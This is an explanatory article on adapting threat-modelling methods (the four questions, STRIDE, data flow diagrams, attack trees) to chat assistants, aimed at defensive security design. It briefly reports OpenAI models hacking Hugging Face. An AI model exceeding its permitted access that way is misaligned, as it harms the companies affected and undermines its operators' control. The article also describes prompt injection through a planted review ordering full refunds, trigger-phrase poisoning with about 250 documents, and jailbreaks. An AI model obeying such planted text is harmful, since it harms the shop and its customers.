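# Threat modelling for AI systems: the four-question method applied to conversational AI

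## Threat modelling, the four questions and the parts of a chat system

Threat modelling means studying a description of a system to find what could go wrong with it, preferably while the design is still easy to change. Microsoft wrote down its first formal method in 1999, and the practice has since become a normal part of security engineering, alongside code review and testing. A team records its work in a threat model as it draws the system, lists the ways the system could fail or an attacker could break it, decides what to do about each, and checks its own work.

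In the *Threat Modeling Manifesto*, fifteen practitioners and academics defined threat modelling as "analyzing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy characteristics" (Braiterman, Shostack, Marcil and colleagues, 2020). Because the analysis works on a description of the system, a team can start before anyone has written code, but it will tend to miss whatever the description leaves out.

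The Manifesto organises the work around four questions. The team usually answers the first, "What are we working on?", with a drawing. It answers the second, "What can go wrong?", with a list of threats. For the third, "What are we going to do about it?", the team decides whether to change the design or accept the problem. For the fourth, "Did we do a good enough job?", it reviews its own analysis.

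None of this is specific to computers. The University of Wisconsin's *Overview of Threat Modeling* (2025), a textbook chapter, begins with a traveller who has an evening flight from Chicago and lives 150 miles from the airport. The traveller leaves five hours early to allow for traffic, roadworks, a flat tyre and long security queues. Five hours would not be enough if all of these happened on one trip, but the traveller thinks that is unlikely and does not want to spend the whole day at the airport. Security practitioners call the risk that remains after such a decision the residual risk.

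Chat systems are a recent and rather awkward subject for threat modelling, because the people who devised it had in mind software whose behaviour engineers write line by line. A language model produces text by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. A chat system is the whole product around such a model, from the page where the customer types to the logs. How much of the method carries over to chat systems depends partly on what its creators meant by it, and they revised its wording several times.

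### How the questions got their wording

In *The threats to our products*, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) asked every Microsoft product team to look for six types of threat at the design stage: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The initials spell STRIDE. The article ran in an internal journal and, according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, was not public for more than a decade. The 1999 article also distinguishes three terms that are still often confused. A threat is any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that would have an undesirable effect on the system. A vulnerability is the unfortunate characteristic that makes the threat possible, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit a vulnerability. The words "or otherwise" matter a good deal for chat systems, where many things go wrong without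 an intruder.

Microsoft's method grew over the next few years. In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, Shostack (2008) counts nine steps in one published version and as many as eleven in others, and guesses that most of the people who followed them had received at most two hours of training in recent years. In slides for a conference talk, Shostack (2008) lists complaints about the process, including that it only worked with an expert in the room. Shostack, who was in charge of the method at the time, responded by cutting it to four steps: draw the system, list the threats, mitigate them, and validate the result. In July 2008, his magazine article *Reinvigorate your Threat Modeling Process* still outlined five steps.

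Shostack's 2014 book, *Threat Modeling*, turned the steps into questions. *Getting Started*, O'Reilly's extract from the book, has the version in the first column below. The book's own introduction, reprinted in Packt's *How To Use This Book*, adds a few words to the second question. In a short guide for security managers, also titled *Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2017) had switched to the wording he still uses.

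| O'Reilly extract, 2014 | Shostack, 2017 | Manifesto, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| What are you building? | What are we working on? | What are we working on? |
| What can go wrong? | What can go wrong? | What can go wrong? |
| What should you do about those things that can go wrong? | What are we going to do about it? | What are we going to do about it? |
| Did you do a decent job of analysis? | Did we do a good job? | Did we do a good enough job? |

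Shostack (2024) explains these changes in wording in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*. "Building" invites a team to analyse the whole product, including parts it finished long ago, and he compares changing finished software to breaking up poured concrete. "Working on" narrows the question to what the team is changing now, where the problems it finds have a decent chance of being fixed. "You" was a consultant's word that left security staff outside the project, while "we" includes them. "We" also makes the team specify whose view it is taking, since the people who write a mobile app and the people who run its servers can each deal best with threats to their own part.

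The narrower scope can miss threats that show up only in a view of the whole system. Shostack concedes in a footnote that some practitioners worry about these "compositional threats", but replies that ever larger drawings yield fewer findings that anybody can act on. *Threat Modeling* (2006), an earlier article he co-wrote with Hernan, Lambert and others, took the worry more seriously. It observed that threats frequently appear only when systems are joined, because joining them breaks assumptions on which the separate parts relied. A chat system consists largely of such joins. The model may come from one company, the documents from another and the order database from a third, and a team that looks only at its own piece could answer all four questions sensibly and still miss threats that arise where the pieces connect.

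Shostack helped to write the Manifesto and departs from it only in preferring "good" to "good enough". His co-authors had beginners in mind, and "good enough" lets a beginner stop and judge the work at hand without an arbitrary standard of "good". Shostack accepts this, but objects that nobody can easily tell what good enough would be, and that the phrase draws attention away from the long run, where a team can see whether penetration tests (attacks that a company commissions on itself) and incident reports turn up fewer problems than before. The long run is probably the better test for a product whose supplier may replace the underlying model next quarter, though a team also needs some way of deciding that it has finished for today. In everyday use, people mix the versions. The *Threat Modeling Project* page from OWASP, a non-profit body that publishes security guidance, uses both "working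 on" and "building", and both "good" and "good enough".

The Manifesto does not mention AI, but some of its advice fits chat systems better than it fits most software. It values "continuous refinement over a single delivery". This matters for a chat system because an operator who replaces one version of the language model with the next changes how the product behaves, even though the system diagram stays the same. The Manifesto also warns against an anti-pattern it calls "Perfect Representation", the search for a single correct diagram. It recommends several diagrams, since each may reveal different problems. For a chat system, a diagram of where data is stored would have little in common with a diagram of whose words reach the model.

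Another anti-pattern, "Tendency to Overfocus", is paying undue attention to adversaries, assets or techniques. A team that thinks only of adversaries will not ask what happens when the chatbot misinforms an honest customer about a refund. It is a little unclear whether such an error counts as a threat under the Manifesto's definition, which refers to security and privacy. The Manifesto mentions safety only when it says who should do threat modelling. Kohnfelder and Garg's older definition is broad enough to include the error.

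### The basic tools, on a login page

A web login has few enough parts to keep in mind at once. A customer types a name and password into a browser, and a program on a shop's server checks them against its records and lets the customer in if they match.

The usual drawing is a data flow diagram, which has four kinds of element: external entities, which are people and systems outside the team's control; processes, which are running code; data stores, which hold data at rest; and data flows, which are drawn as arrows between the other elements. The login has one external entity (the customer with a browser), one process (the login program) and two data stores (the account records and a log of attempts). Five arrows connect them. Two run between the customer and the program, one carrying the name and password and the other carrying the reply. Two more run between the program and the account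 records, one carrying a query and the other returning a record. The fifth carries an entry from the program to the log.

This diagram breaks one of the rules Hernan and colleagues give for spotting a bad diagram, because it shows data going into the log but nobody reading it. Somebody in the shop presumably does read it, or should, and a person who can read a log of login attempts is worth including on the diagram.

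A dotted line, the trust boundary, crosses the two arrows between browser and program. Shostack's 2008 paper defines it as a place where the two sides operate at different privilege levels, and his 2017 guide as the edge of what is under your direct control. Hernan and colleagues define it as the border between trusted and untrusted elements, and admit that this is perhaps the most subjective part of the drawing. All three definitions put the line in the same place on the login page. The browser is on the untrusted side because an attacker can bypass it and send the server any bytes. Teaching notes from Tufts University draw the practical rule that requests crossing a boundary often need authentication and authorisation, and that the program may need to treat the data that comes with them as untrusted until it has validated it.

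Shostack has recently dropped the word "trust" from "trust boundary". In *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2026), he explains that students got stuck on what "trust" meant, while everyone understood "boundary". He also partly blames weak boundaries for OpenAI's models hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

STRIDE provides prompts for answering the second question. Each of its six threats is the failure of a property the system should have. The pairing of threats and properties below comes from Hernan and colleagues, and the login examples are invented.

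| Threat | Property that fails | On the login page |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A stranger logs in with a customer's leaked password |
| Tampering | Integrity | An intruder changes the email address in an account record |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A customer denies having logged in, and no log entry settles the matter |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An error message reveals which email addresses have accounts |
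| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of login attempts keeps customers out |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An ordinary customer obtains an administrator's session |

A team can brainstorm from this list, and experts often do. Microsoft wanted a method that non-experts could repeat, so it matched the threats to the elements of the diagram. On its chart, external entities are open to spoofing and repudiation. Data flows and data stores are open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. Processes are open to all six threats. Data stores that hold logs are also open to repudiation, because someone who can delete a log can deny what they did.

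The chart yields 30 questions for the login as first drawn: two for the customer, six for the program, three for the account records, four for the log and fifteen for the five arrows. Shostack says in his 2008 paper that a typical diagram has 10 to 150 elements, so the chart can yield hundreds of questions. In his slides from that year, the minimum is to cover each element that touches a trust boundary. For the login, those are the customer, the program and the two arrows between them, which reduces the total to 14 questions. The chart reflects the kinds of flaw for which Microsoft was issuing updates, and Shostack expected other organisations to extend or replace it.

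People who use the method report that it finds real problems. Hernan and colleagues found a design issue "in nearly every case" when teams inside Microsoft tried it. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling from the Front Lines* (2012), by an employee who had spent about nine months building threat models with customers, reports insecure design in every engagement. Both reports come from people who teach the method, and neither compares it with a team that spent the same hours on something else. When a reviewer asked for evidence that Microsoft's approaches were the right ones, Shostack wrote in 2008 that he claimed only that they were useful.

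STRIDE begins from the parts of a system. An attack tree begins from what the attacker wants. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, puts the goal at the root and the ways of reaching it on branches below. Some branches are alternatives, and he calls the node above them an OR node. Others are steps that the attacker must all complete, under an AND node. A two-branch tree for the login, with invented prices, might look like this:

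- Goal: get into a customer's account (OR)
  - Use the customer's password (OR)
    - Buy it from a list of leaked passwords: $5
    - Trick the customer into typing it on a fake page: $40
  - Reset the password (AND)
    - Ask the site for a reset link: $0
    - Break into the customer's mailbox: $200

An OR node costs as much as its cheapest child, and an AND node costs the sum of its children. The password branch comes to $5, the reset branch to $200, and the goal to $5. Suppose the shop now requires a one-time code from the customer's phone at every login, which adds $300 to each way of using the password. The password branch rises to $305, but the goal rises only to $200, because the attacker will go through the mailbox instead. In Schneier's example, the owner of a safe pays the person who knows the combination enough to raise the price of a bribe from $20,000 to $80,000. The cheapest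 attack is then a different one, which costs $60,000.

Trees also remind a team of threats it might otherwise miss. Hernan and colleagues describe an imaginary system that collects sales figures. Their walk through its elements missed that a salesman could submit the same genuine figures twice and win a trip to Hawaii. They found the threat with a ready-made tree for tampering with data flows, which included a question about repeated messages. Shostack (2014), in *Attack Trees*, treats trees as one of several ways to answer the second question, and suggests checking every node for another way in. The team may still miss one, and Schneier says the same of his own method.

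### One message through a chat system

Suppose the shop adds a chat assistant to its support page, and a customer writes that a parcel never arrived and asks for a refund.

Ordinary software first receives the message and assembles the text that the language model will read. The text begins with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. Here, the assistant must be polite, discuss only orders and promise no refund above fifty dollars. The conversation history follows, with everything the customer and the assistant have written so far. The software has to resend it every time because the model keeps nothing from one reply to the next. Some products add a memory, notes that the software saved from earlier conversations. The software then searches the shop's documents and copies in whatever looks relevant, a step called retrieval. In this case it might find a page of the returns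 policy and an old customer review that complains about the courier.

All of this, with the new message at the end, goes into the context window, which is all the text the model reads when it writes a reply. Markers show which parts came from the operator and which from the customer. But the model reads those markers as more text, which is part of why it is vulnerable to prompt injection (text that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not authorise).

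The model then writes its reply one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A customer who repeats the same complaint tomorrow may well therefore get a differently worded reply, and occasionally one that differs in substance.

If the operator has connected tools, the model may write a tool call before it replies. A tool call is a request for other software to do something, such as look up the order. The surrounding software, not the model, carries out the request, using whatever access the operator has granted. It then adds the result to the context window, and the model runs again on the longer text. This cycle can repeat several times, and the second call might be to issue the refund.

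Before the customer sees the answer, a filter may check it for things the operator does not want said. Some filters are lists of forbidden phrases and others are language models, and many products also filter the incoming message. The reply then appears on the customer's screen, and the software records the exchange in a log. On a diagram, this log is a data store much like the login page's log, except that it holds whatever customers typed, which can include details of an illness or somebody else's address.

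Much of this would be easy to draw on a data flow diagram, but the trust boundary is harder to place. The returns policy and the customer review may sit in the same database on the shop's own server. If the boundary marks what the shop controls, both are inside it, even though a stranger wrote the review. The definitions of a trust boundary that led to the same result for the login page lead to different results here, and the model processes both texts in the same way.

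The placing of lines in conventional threat modelling rests on a mostly unstated assumption that a given input takes a known path to a predictable output. An engineer knows, for example, what follows when a password matches and when it does not. The standard advice to accept only what is explicitly allowed depends, as Shostack noted in 2008, on an engineer who knows what to expect. OWASP makes a similar assumption when it advises that the answers to "what can go wrong" are unlikely to change if the architecture, data flows and data structures have not. In a chat system, the expected input is any sentence in any language. Whether the system uses the order database depends on what the model writes, and a new version of the model can change what can go wrong while the diagram stays the same. Ordinary software never fully met the assumption either. Kohnfelder and Garg's examples include many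 buffer overflows, in which over-long input spills into memory that the program uses for something else and so follows a path that nobody drew. But an engineer who finds an overflow can close that path, whereas the shop bought its assistant to answer questions that nobody had planned for.

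## What are we working on? Drawing a chat system

A drawing of the shop's assistant needs very few boxes. *Threat Modeling LLM Applications*, by the security consultant GTKlondike, draws such products with four: outside sources of text (users, websites, emails), the model, the functions it can call, and private data. A trust boundary separates the model from each of the other three. The boundary between the model and the outside sources runs in both directions, because anyone who controls part of what the model reads can also control part of what it writes. For instance, a reply might carry a script that runs in the customer's browser.

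*Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2025) uses 49 elements to diagram a single healthcare assistant. A system can be drawn correctly in more than one way, but a team applies the STRIDE questions only to what is drawn, so the choice of what to draw largely determines which threats it finds.

### A healthcare assistant in 49 elements

Nagaraja and Bahsi started from openCHA, an open-source framework for chat assistants that answer health questions. Their version serves patients and doctors.

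| Kind of element | Number | In the healthcare assistant |
|---|---|---|
| External entities | 5 | User, translator, medical knowledge base, outside analysis models, third-party repository that supplies the language model |
| Processes | 7 | Web application, healthcare platform, task executor, task planner, language model, model deployment, performance monitoring |
| Data stores | 4 | Patient database, data pipeline, model store, metrics and logs |
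| Data flows | 33 | For example, the user's question to the web application, or a new model version from the repository |

Suppose a patient asks a question in Spanish. The web application passes it to the task executor, which sends it to the translator and requests the patient's records from the healthcare platform. The task planner turns the results into a structured prompt for the language model. The planner and the model may exchange messages several times before the patient gets an answer. Meanwhile, the data pipeline keeps the intermediate results, and the monitoring process writes to the logs.

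The assistant's design changes two things in openCHA, and both changes were made before the search for threats began. openCHA calls a model that another company hosts, while the assistant runs a downloaded model on its own servers. openCHA also treats the healthcare platform as an outside resource, but the new design moves it inside the system because it holds patient records. Both changes keep sensitive data under the owner's control. They also affect the threat analysis, since the STRIDE chart assigns two threats to an external entity and six to a process.

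If the team considers repudiation for every data store, as Nagaraja and Bahsi do, the chart yields 167 questions for this diagram: 10 for the entities, 42 for the processes, 16 for the stores and 99 for the flows. For lack of space, Nagaraja and Bahsi work through only four elements in the published paper (the user, the user's question to the web application, the data pipeline and the language model), so readers cannot tell how many of the other 45 elements would have produced anything new.

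The diagram has eight trust boundaries, which enclose the user, the healthcare platform with its database, the external resources, the orchestrator (task executor, task planner and data pipeline), the language model, the third-party repository, the parts that manage model versions, and the parts that keep logs. The language model has its own boundary, and everything that enters or leaves it is treated as untrusted. For the other boundaries, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026), a follow-up on the same assistant, treats flows that cross a boundary as potential attack paths and flows inside one as secure because the components trust each other.

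This rule saves a lot of work, but it suits the orchestrator's boundary less well than some others, because a team that followed it strictly would trust outside text as soon as the orchestrator had accepted it. Text from the knowledge base crosses into the orchestrator once, and the data pipeline may then store it. When the task planner later reads the text, it stays inside the boundary, so the rule exempts that flow from analysis. The text crosses a boundary again only on its way to the language model, after the planner has mixed it with the patient's question and records. The paper does examine the data pipeline as a store, and it lists attackers who insert misleading metadata there.

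### Process, data store or somebody else's service

The least obvious choice in drawing the diagram was how to classify the language model. Nagaraja and Bahsi considered its role in the system, how much control they had over it and how it fitted the architecture. They treated it as a process because it actively works on input and helps plan what the assistant does next. Drawing it as any other type of element would have removed threats from the list.

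| How the team draws the model | Threats the chart assigns | Threats that drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Process | All six | None |
| Data store | Tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service | Spoofing, elevation of privilege |
| External entity | Spoofing, repudiation | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service, elevation of privilege |

Drawing the model as a data store would leave out two serious threats. The first is spoofing, where an attacker might pose as the task planner and send the model malicious prompts. The second is elevation of privilege, where misconfigured access controls might give the model access to patient data or critical actions it should not have.

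There is still a case for drawing the model as a data store, because at rest it is a large file of numbers, and answering a question does not change it. The healthcare diagram includes both a model store for the file and a process for the running model. A team that hosts its own model probably needs both elements, because an intruder can steal or replace the file, while a misleading prompt can affect only the running model.

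A company that calls a model over the internet has a harder choice about how to draw it. Nagaraja and Bahsi say they would have drawn such a model as an external entity, with impersonation and poor accountability as the main threats. An attacker might, for example, steal the access key or set up a fake endpoint. Drawing the model this way follows the convention that external entities are outside the team's control, and it works tolerably well for a translation service. But prompt injection works equally well on hosted and downloaded models. The chart doesn't list tampering for external entities, so a team that draws the model as one isn't reminded to look for it there. The team would have to find the same threat on the flows into the model, or at the task executor, which carries out the model's requests. The chart still covers both, but a beginner might not think to look there for the model's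 mistakes.

### Whether the notation needs new symbols

Shostack (2026) writes in *PHANTOM-B*, a white paper that mainly lists threats for language models, that data flow diagrams "don't even require extension" to include language models or other parts of generative AI. His example uses the usual shapes to show a client, a front end, a program that runs the model, the model weights from Hugging Face, and the training that produced them. One of the special questions in a guide to machine learning is whether the system trains on input from users. In a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack treats this as a question about whether the team's diagram includes its training data.

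Other researchers think that the familiar shapes omit too much. Mauri and Damiani (2021), in *STRIDE-AI*, begin with the assets of a machine-learning system and define the security properties that each should have. An Encyclopedia.pub entry sorts such assets into data, models, actors, processes, tools and artefacts, with the caveat that the classification must be updated as the technology changes. A list of assets does not show how they connect, however. *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* criticises Mauri and Damiani's work, among others, for lacking proper system modelling, and places machine-learning assets in a data flow diagram instead.

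von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, built a drawing tool, ThreatFinderAI, with 72 extra symbols. Each represents one asset from a report by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and each carries a hidden label for its category, such as data, model or actor. The tool reads the labels and looks up matching threats in published catalogues. In one case study, a law firm wanted a hosted language model to draft objection letters from its customer records. The tool found ten assets in the drawing. Once the firm had chosen confidentiality as its goal, the tool narrowed these to four: customer information, case files, prompt input and prompt output. For the customer information it proposed six threats, three of which applied once the system was in use. One of these, theft from the customer database, was already familiar to the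 firm. The others were that customer data might leak through the prompt and that sensitive data might appear in the output.

An ordinary diagram would probably have led to the same two new threats. It would show one arrow carrying the prompt to the model and another carrying the letter back, and the STRIDE chart assigns information disclosure to both. The extra symbols matter more when a program looks up the threats, because a program, unlike a person who knows the system, cannot tell from a plain cylinder marked "reviews" that strangers wrote the contents.

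A simple diagram tends to hide what goes into the prompt. In the healthcare assistant, one arrow from the task planner to the model can carry the patient's question, a health record and a passage from an outside knowledge base. *Threat Modeling for AI*, an Intel paper (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025), divides AI assets into eight types and splits the input into the user's message, the conversation history, additions (such as retrieved text and the system prompt), tool descriptions and tool call results. It then considers what an attacker can do to each part. Someone who can rewrite a tool's description may be unable to read the user's message, but can still add text to the combined prompt. The paper calls this ability to write without reading "contribute", and says it is what enables prompt injection.

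The shop's old customer review fits this description. The reviewer could write anything in the review but couldn't read the rest of the prompt, and the review still ended up in the context window. A team can show this without new symbols by drawing the software that assembles the prompt as a separate process, with an arrow from each source labelled with who wrote the text. Drawing six arrows instead of one matters more here than the choice of notation.

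### Who "we" are

A chat system usually has more than one owner, and Shostack's "we" could mean any of them. The shop's system might have four, though the company that trains the model often hosts it too.

| Party | Can change | Has to work around |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer of the model | Training data, what the model learns to refuse | The tools that callers connect to it |
| Provider that hosts it | Access to the service, how long logs last, which versions remain available | The text that callers send |
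| Shop that calls it | System prompt, retrieved documents, tools, filters, choice of model | Training data and, usually, the model's weights |
| Team that owns the refund feature | Limits and checks in the refund code | Everything the model reads before it requests a refund |

Suppose the old customer review contains an instruction to refund every order in full. The trainer can try to make the model less likely to follow it. The shop can stop retrieving reviews when a customer asks for a refund. The refund team can do neither, but it can write code that rejects any refund above fifty dollars, whatever the model requests. Nagaraja and Bahsi found prompt injection at two places in their diagram, the user's message to the web application and the model itself. They observed that security staff would filter the message, while data scientists would adjust the model. The two groups often work separately,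 so each could reasonably assume the other had dealt with the problem.

PHANTOM-B is for callers, so Shostack leaves out threats that only a trainer could act on. He keeps training data quality on the list because a caller can consider it when choosing a model. In their 2025 paper, Nagaraja and Bahsi instead assign the poisoning of training data (planting texts there to change how the model behaves) to service-level agreements, the contracts in which a supplier guarantees certain standards. For the repository that supplies the model, they consider only whether an update comes from the genuine source and whether the system can track its receipt.

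If someone poisoned the model before its release, both checks will still succeed. The genuine repository will send the model over a secure connection, the logs will record its arrival, and the hospital will install it. Shostack, citing a 2025 paper by Souly and colleagues, says that roughly 250 planted documents are enough to poison models across a very wide range of sizes, and that poisoning can make a model do a particular thing whenever a particular phrase appears. A trainer that gathers its text from the open web may not know that those documents are there. A contract lets the hospital hold somebody responsible afterwards but doesn't help it notice the problem, and a hospital that downloads a free model may not have a contract.

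GTKlondike also left out poisoning by assuming the model was already complete, and wanted to see a real case outside academic research before adding it to the list. This is a defensible way to keep a first diagram small, at least if the team records the assumption where someone will read it again.

Secrets in the training data can also reach users. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that the training data is not present where the model runs, but the model has memorised part of it, so an attacker can learn about the data by studying the model's answers. Nagaraja and Bahsi include this threat. Their example is an attacker who asks for a patient record similar to that of a named man with epilepsy. But their diagram does not show training data, and they assume no further training on the hospital's own records, so it is a little hard to see how such a record would have entered the model.

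Their later work drops the restriction. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment* covers models that a hospital has trained further on its own material, because hospitals do this in practice. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) covers them too, and adds that another company may host the model. One of its example attacks requires that the model was trained on sensitive health records and that the attacker can reach the model. The main components are the same as in 2025, but changing one written assumption was enough to add threats. A contract with the original supplier would not cover records that the hospital itself had used for training.

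Von der Assen and colleagues advise teams to draw the collection of training data even when a supplier collects it and delivers a ready-made model. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues advise teams to state and justify their security assumptions about every component they cannot inspect. To follow both, the shop might draw a box for the training data outside its own boundary and note its assumption that the supplier screens the data, the evidence for this, and the date on which it will check again. The shop cannot change the data, but it can choose another supplier, test each new version of the model, or limit what the model can do.

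### Where text enters and where output acts

A caller has the most control where software puts text into the prompt and where it turns the model's output into an action. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, separate these two points in an audit of OpenClaw, a program that runs on the user's own computer and uses a language model to operate files, a browser and messaging accounts. Their diagram has three main trust boundaries: where the user's input enters the core of the program, where the core hands work to tools, and where the program connects to the network. At each boundary, they asked what data an attacker might control, what privileged operation follows, and which code lies between them.

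The answers led Zhang and colleagues to split STRIDE's tampering category in two. In one part, untrusted text enters the prompt or the program's memory as if it were a trusted instruction. In the other, untrusted data steers the execution of tools, for example through a file path that leads out of the permitted folder. They separate the two because different code is responsible for each, and an auditor who wrote rules to detect one would miss the other. They later turn their five categories of flaw into five boundaries, each with a yes-or-no question. Where text enters the prompt, the question is whether the text is safe to place among trusted instructions. Where output becomes an action, the question is whether a value is safe to pass to the code that will execute it.

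These lines do not fit Shostack's 2008 definition of a trust boundary as a place where privilege levels differ, because every part of such a program runs with the privileges of the person who started it. Instead, they mark where the possible effects of a piece of text change, as when a sentence in a web page becomes something the model may follow, or a word the model has written becomes part of a command.

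For the shop, the second line is much easier to defend. Almost any sentence may legitimately enter the prompt, because customers write as they please. A refund request consists of an order number and an amount, so ordinary code can check that the order belongs to this customer and that the amount is fifty dollars or less. The old advice to accept only what is explicitly allowed still works for these requests. The code between the two lines also needs care. Zhang and colleagues describe a model that refuses a dangerous request and a parser that then strips out the refusal. Each part may look correct to the person who tested it, but the program as a whole is unsafe.

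Their results give this view some support. They wrote detection rules from 229 published flaws in OpenClaw and tested them on 217 others they had set aside. With one scanning tool, the new rules found 66.8 per cent of the unseen flaws, against 21.7 per cent for the tool's commercial rules. With another tool, the figures were 75.1 and 13.8 per cent. The test does not isolate the effect of splitting tampering in two, and all the flaws come from a single project. On live code, the rules also raised enough false alarms to require a lot of sorting by hand.

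### What the assistant is meant to say

An engineer with a little common sense can work out from the login diagram what the login page is supposed to do, but can't do the same from the diagram of a chat system. A shop and a clinic could run assistants with identical diagrams, yet advice on how much painkiller to take might be a good answer from the clinic's assistant and a bad one from the shop's. The diagram shows where the answer came from and who received it, but the team needs another document to tell whether it was a failure.

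Several of the questions in PHANTOM-B depend on such a document. Shostack asks what happens if hallucinations (false statements that a model produces) "exceed our hopes", when the team needs to justify an output and to whom, and whether the model's biases are acceptable in this use case. A team cannot answer these questions from a drawing, because a drawing does not record the team's hopes or the use case.

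Recent guidance covers part of what a description of a chat system needs. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* recommends that teams map how the system constructs prompts, uses memory, calls tools and takes in outside data, and where a person must approve something. It also lists user trust and the correctness of responses as assets to protect. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) builds its description of the system from a diagram, design documents and requirements specifications. ThreatFinderAI begins with a statement of purpose, a key asset and the property that matters most. None of the three calls for a written policy on what the assistant should say and what it should refuse.

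A one-line statement of purpose can change the ranking of threats before anyone draws the system. The law firm considered the accuracy of its letters less critical than confidentiality, because an adviser would check each letter before using it. This moved errors in the letters down the list. The decision was reasonable, but it depends on the adviser still reading carefully after perhaps several hundred good letters, and the threat model is the place to record that condition.

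The rules in the shop's system prompt are the beginnings of a policy, but they are instructions to a model and don't cover many ordinary conversations. A customer might ask whether the law entitles her to a refund, or mention in passing that she is ill and the missing parcel contained her medicine. The assistant will reply either way. If the shop has not written down what a good reply would be, the people who test the assistant, write its filters and handle complaints will each have to decide whether its reply was faulty.

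## What can go wrong? STRIDE adapted to language models

A team could apply the six STRIDE questions unchanged to a chat system and find real problems, but it might overlook those peculiar to the model. Shostack discusses perturbation attacks on the Shostack + Friends Blog. These are small changes to an input, such as a clinical image, that make a model misread it. He classifies what the attacker does in his example as tampering, one of the original six threats, but he would not generally expect an analysis centred on STRIDE to discover such attacks unless the analysts had special training. Someone who already knows about the attack can easily classify it as tampering, but the word does little to bring it to mind.

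To make STRIDE a better reminder of what can go wrong, some researchers keep the six letters and reinterpret each one for AI, while others add a letter.

### Threats derived from the failure of assets

Mauri and Damiani's 2021 method starts from a system's assets and keeps STRIDE's six threat categories. They were thinking mainly of models that classify or forecast. *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) expanded the method with failure mode and effects analysis, a technique from engineering. The team lists what each asset is for, what it depends on, and which defects could stop it from serving its purpose, then matches those defects to STRIDE threats. The team works from plain questions, such as what the asset must not do and how someone could misuse it.

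The assets cover the whole life cycle, from the requirements and raw data to the deployed model and its outputs. Labelled training data, for example, fails when someone deletes enough items, adds enough false ones or changes enough labels. Mauri and Damiani connected such failures to STRIDE by redefining the six security properties for machine learning.

| Threat | Property that fails | What the property means for a model |
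|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | The model verifiably produced the output |
| Tampering | Integrity | Unauthorised parties cannot change or add to information that the model uses or produces at any stage |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model produced the output |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Using the model exposes nothing except its input and output |
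| Denial of service | Availability | The model gives useful outputs, clearly different from random noise |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Only authorised parties can submit inputs and receive the matching outputs |

For training data, they define confidentiality more exactly. Let F be a model trained on a data set f, and let F′ be the model produced by replacing one entry e in f with a random entry r before training. The data set is confidential if someone who observes F in operation can infer the same information about e as someone who observes F′. In a hospital's data set, e might be one patient's record.

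The case study is a solar energy company that uses a model to predict hardware failures. An attacker could tamper with the training data by adding false readings or changing the labels on genuine ones. The company's data loggers sign each reading, which rules out false readings. But its platform adds the labels afterwards, so the signatures do not protect them. A catalogue of attacks might well have listed changed labels, but the company had to trace its own data to find this gap.

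The definitions fit a chat system less well. The definition of confidentiality allows a model to expose its input, which is harmless if the person who reads the output also supplied the input. But the shop's customer supplies only part of it, and an assistant that reveals its system prompt to the customer still meets the definition because the system prompt is also input. The definition of authorisation works better for the old customer review, since nobody authorised the reviewer to submit text to the model. But it doesn't cover a jailbreak (a prompt that leads a model to produce what its safety training should prevent) when the prompt comes from a customer who is entitled to use the assistant.

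### Six letters with new meanings

*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) describes a separate framework with the same name as Mauri and Damiani's. The framework assigns one AI threat to each letter of STRIDE. A team using it maps its data flows, considers the six threats at each trust boundary, builds attack trees and chooses defences by risk score.

Spoofing becomes model impersonation. The example is a service that claims to offer free access to GPT-4 and records the proprietary code users paste into it. The shop's equivalent would be a fake support page with a chatbot that collects card numbers. This threat is useful to include, but here it replaces the older question of who is pretending to be the customer. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review based on 198 publications, keeps that question and applies it to developers and administrators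 too. A threat model for a chat system should also cover text that poses as an instruction from the operator.

Tampering becomes data or model poisoning, which permanently changes how a model behaves. This is mainly a problem for whoever trains the model. An intruder who edits the shop's returns policy changes only the replies that draw on that page, and only until somebody corrects it. Moia and colleagues cover such cases because they count changes to retrieved documents, the model's inputs and outputs, and configuration files as tampering.

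Repudiation becomes lost provenance, where nobody can trace an output to its source, for instance because someone has disabled the logs. If a customer claims that a shop's chat assistant promised her eighty dollars, the shop can check what it said in the conversation log. To find out why it said that, the shop also needs the retrieved documents, the system prompt and the model version. Moia and colleagues add the reverse problem, in which a stranger misuses somebody's account and the real user cannot prove that she didn't send the messages.

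Information disclosure becomes model inversion, which Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz describe as recovering memorised training data by querying the model. Their example is an attacker who reconstructs patient data by repeatedly querying a medical model. But the shop did not train its model, and most of what it needs to keep secret reaches the model through the context window: the system prompt, the customer's orders and perhaps notes from earlier conversations. If a faulty search retrieves another customer's address, the assistant can reveal it in a single reply to an honest question. A team that looked only for model inversion would miss this leak, which is probably more likely for the shop. Moia and colleagues' definition includes retrieved data, and they warn that a service shared by many users must keep each user's context separate.

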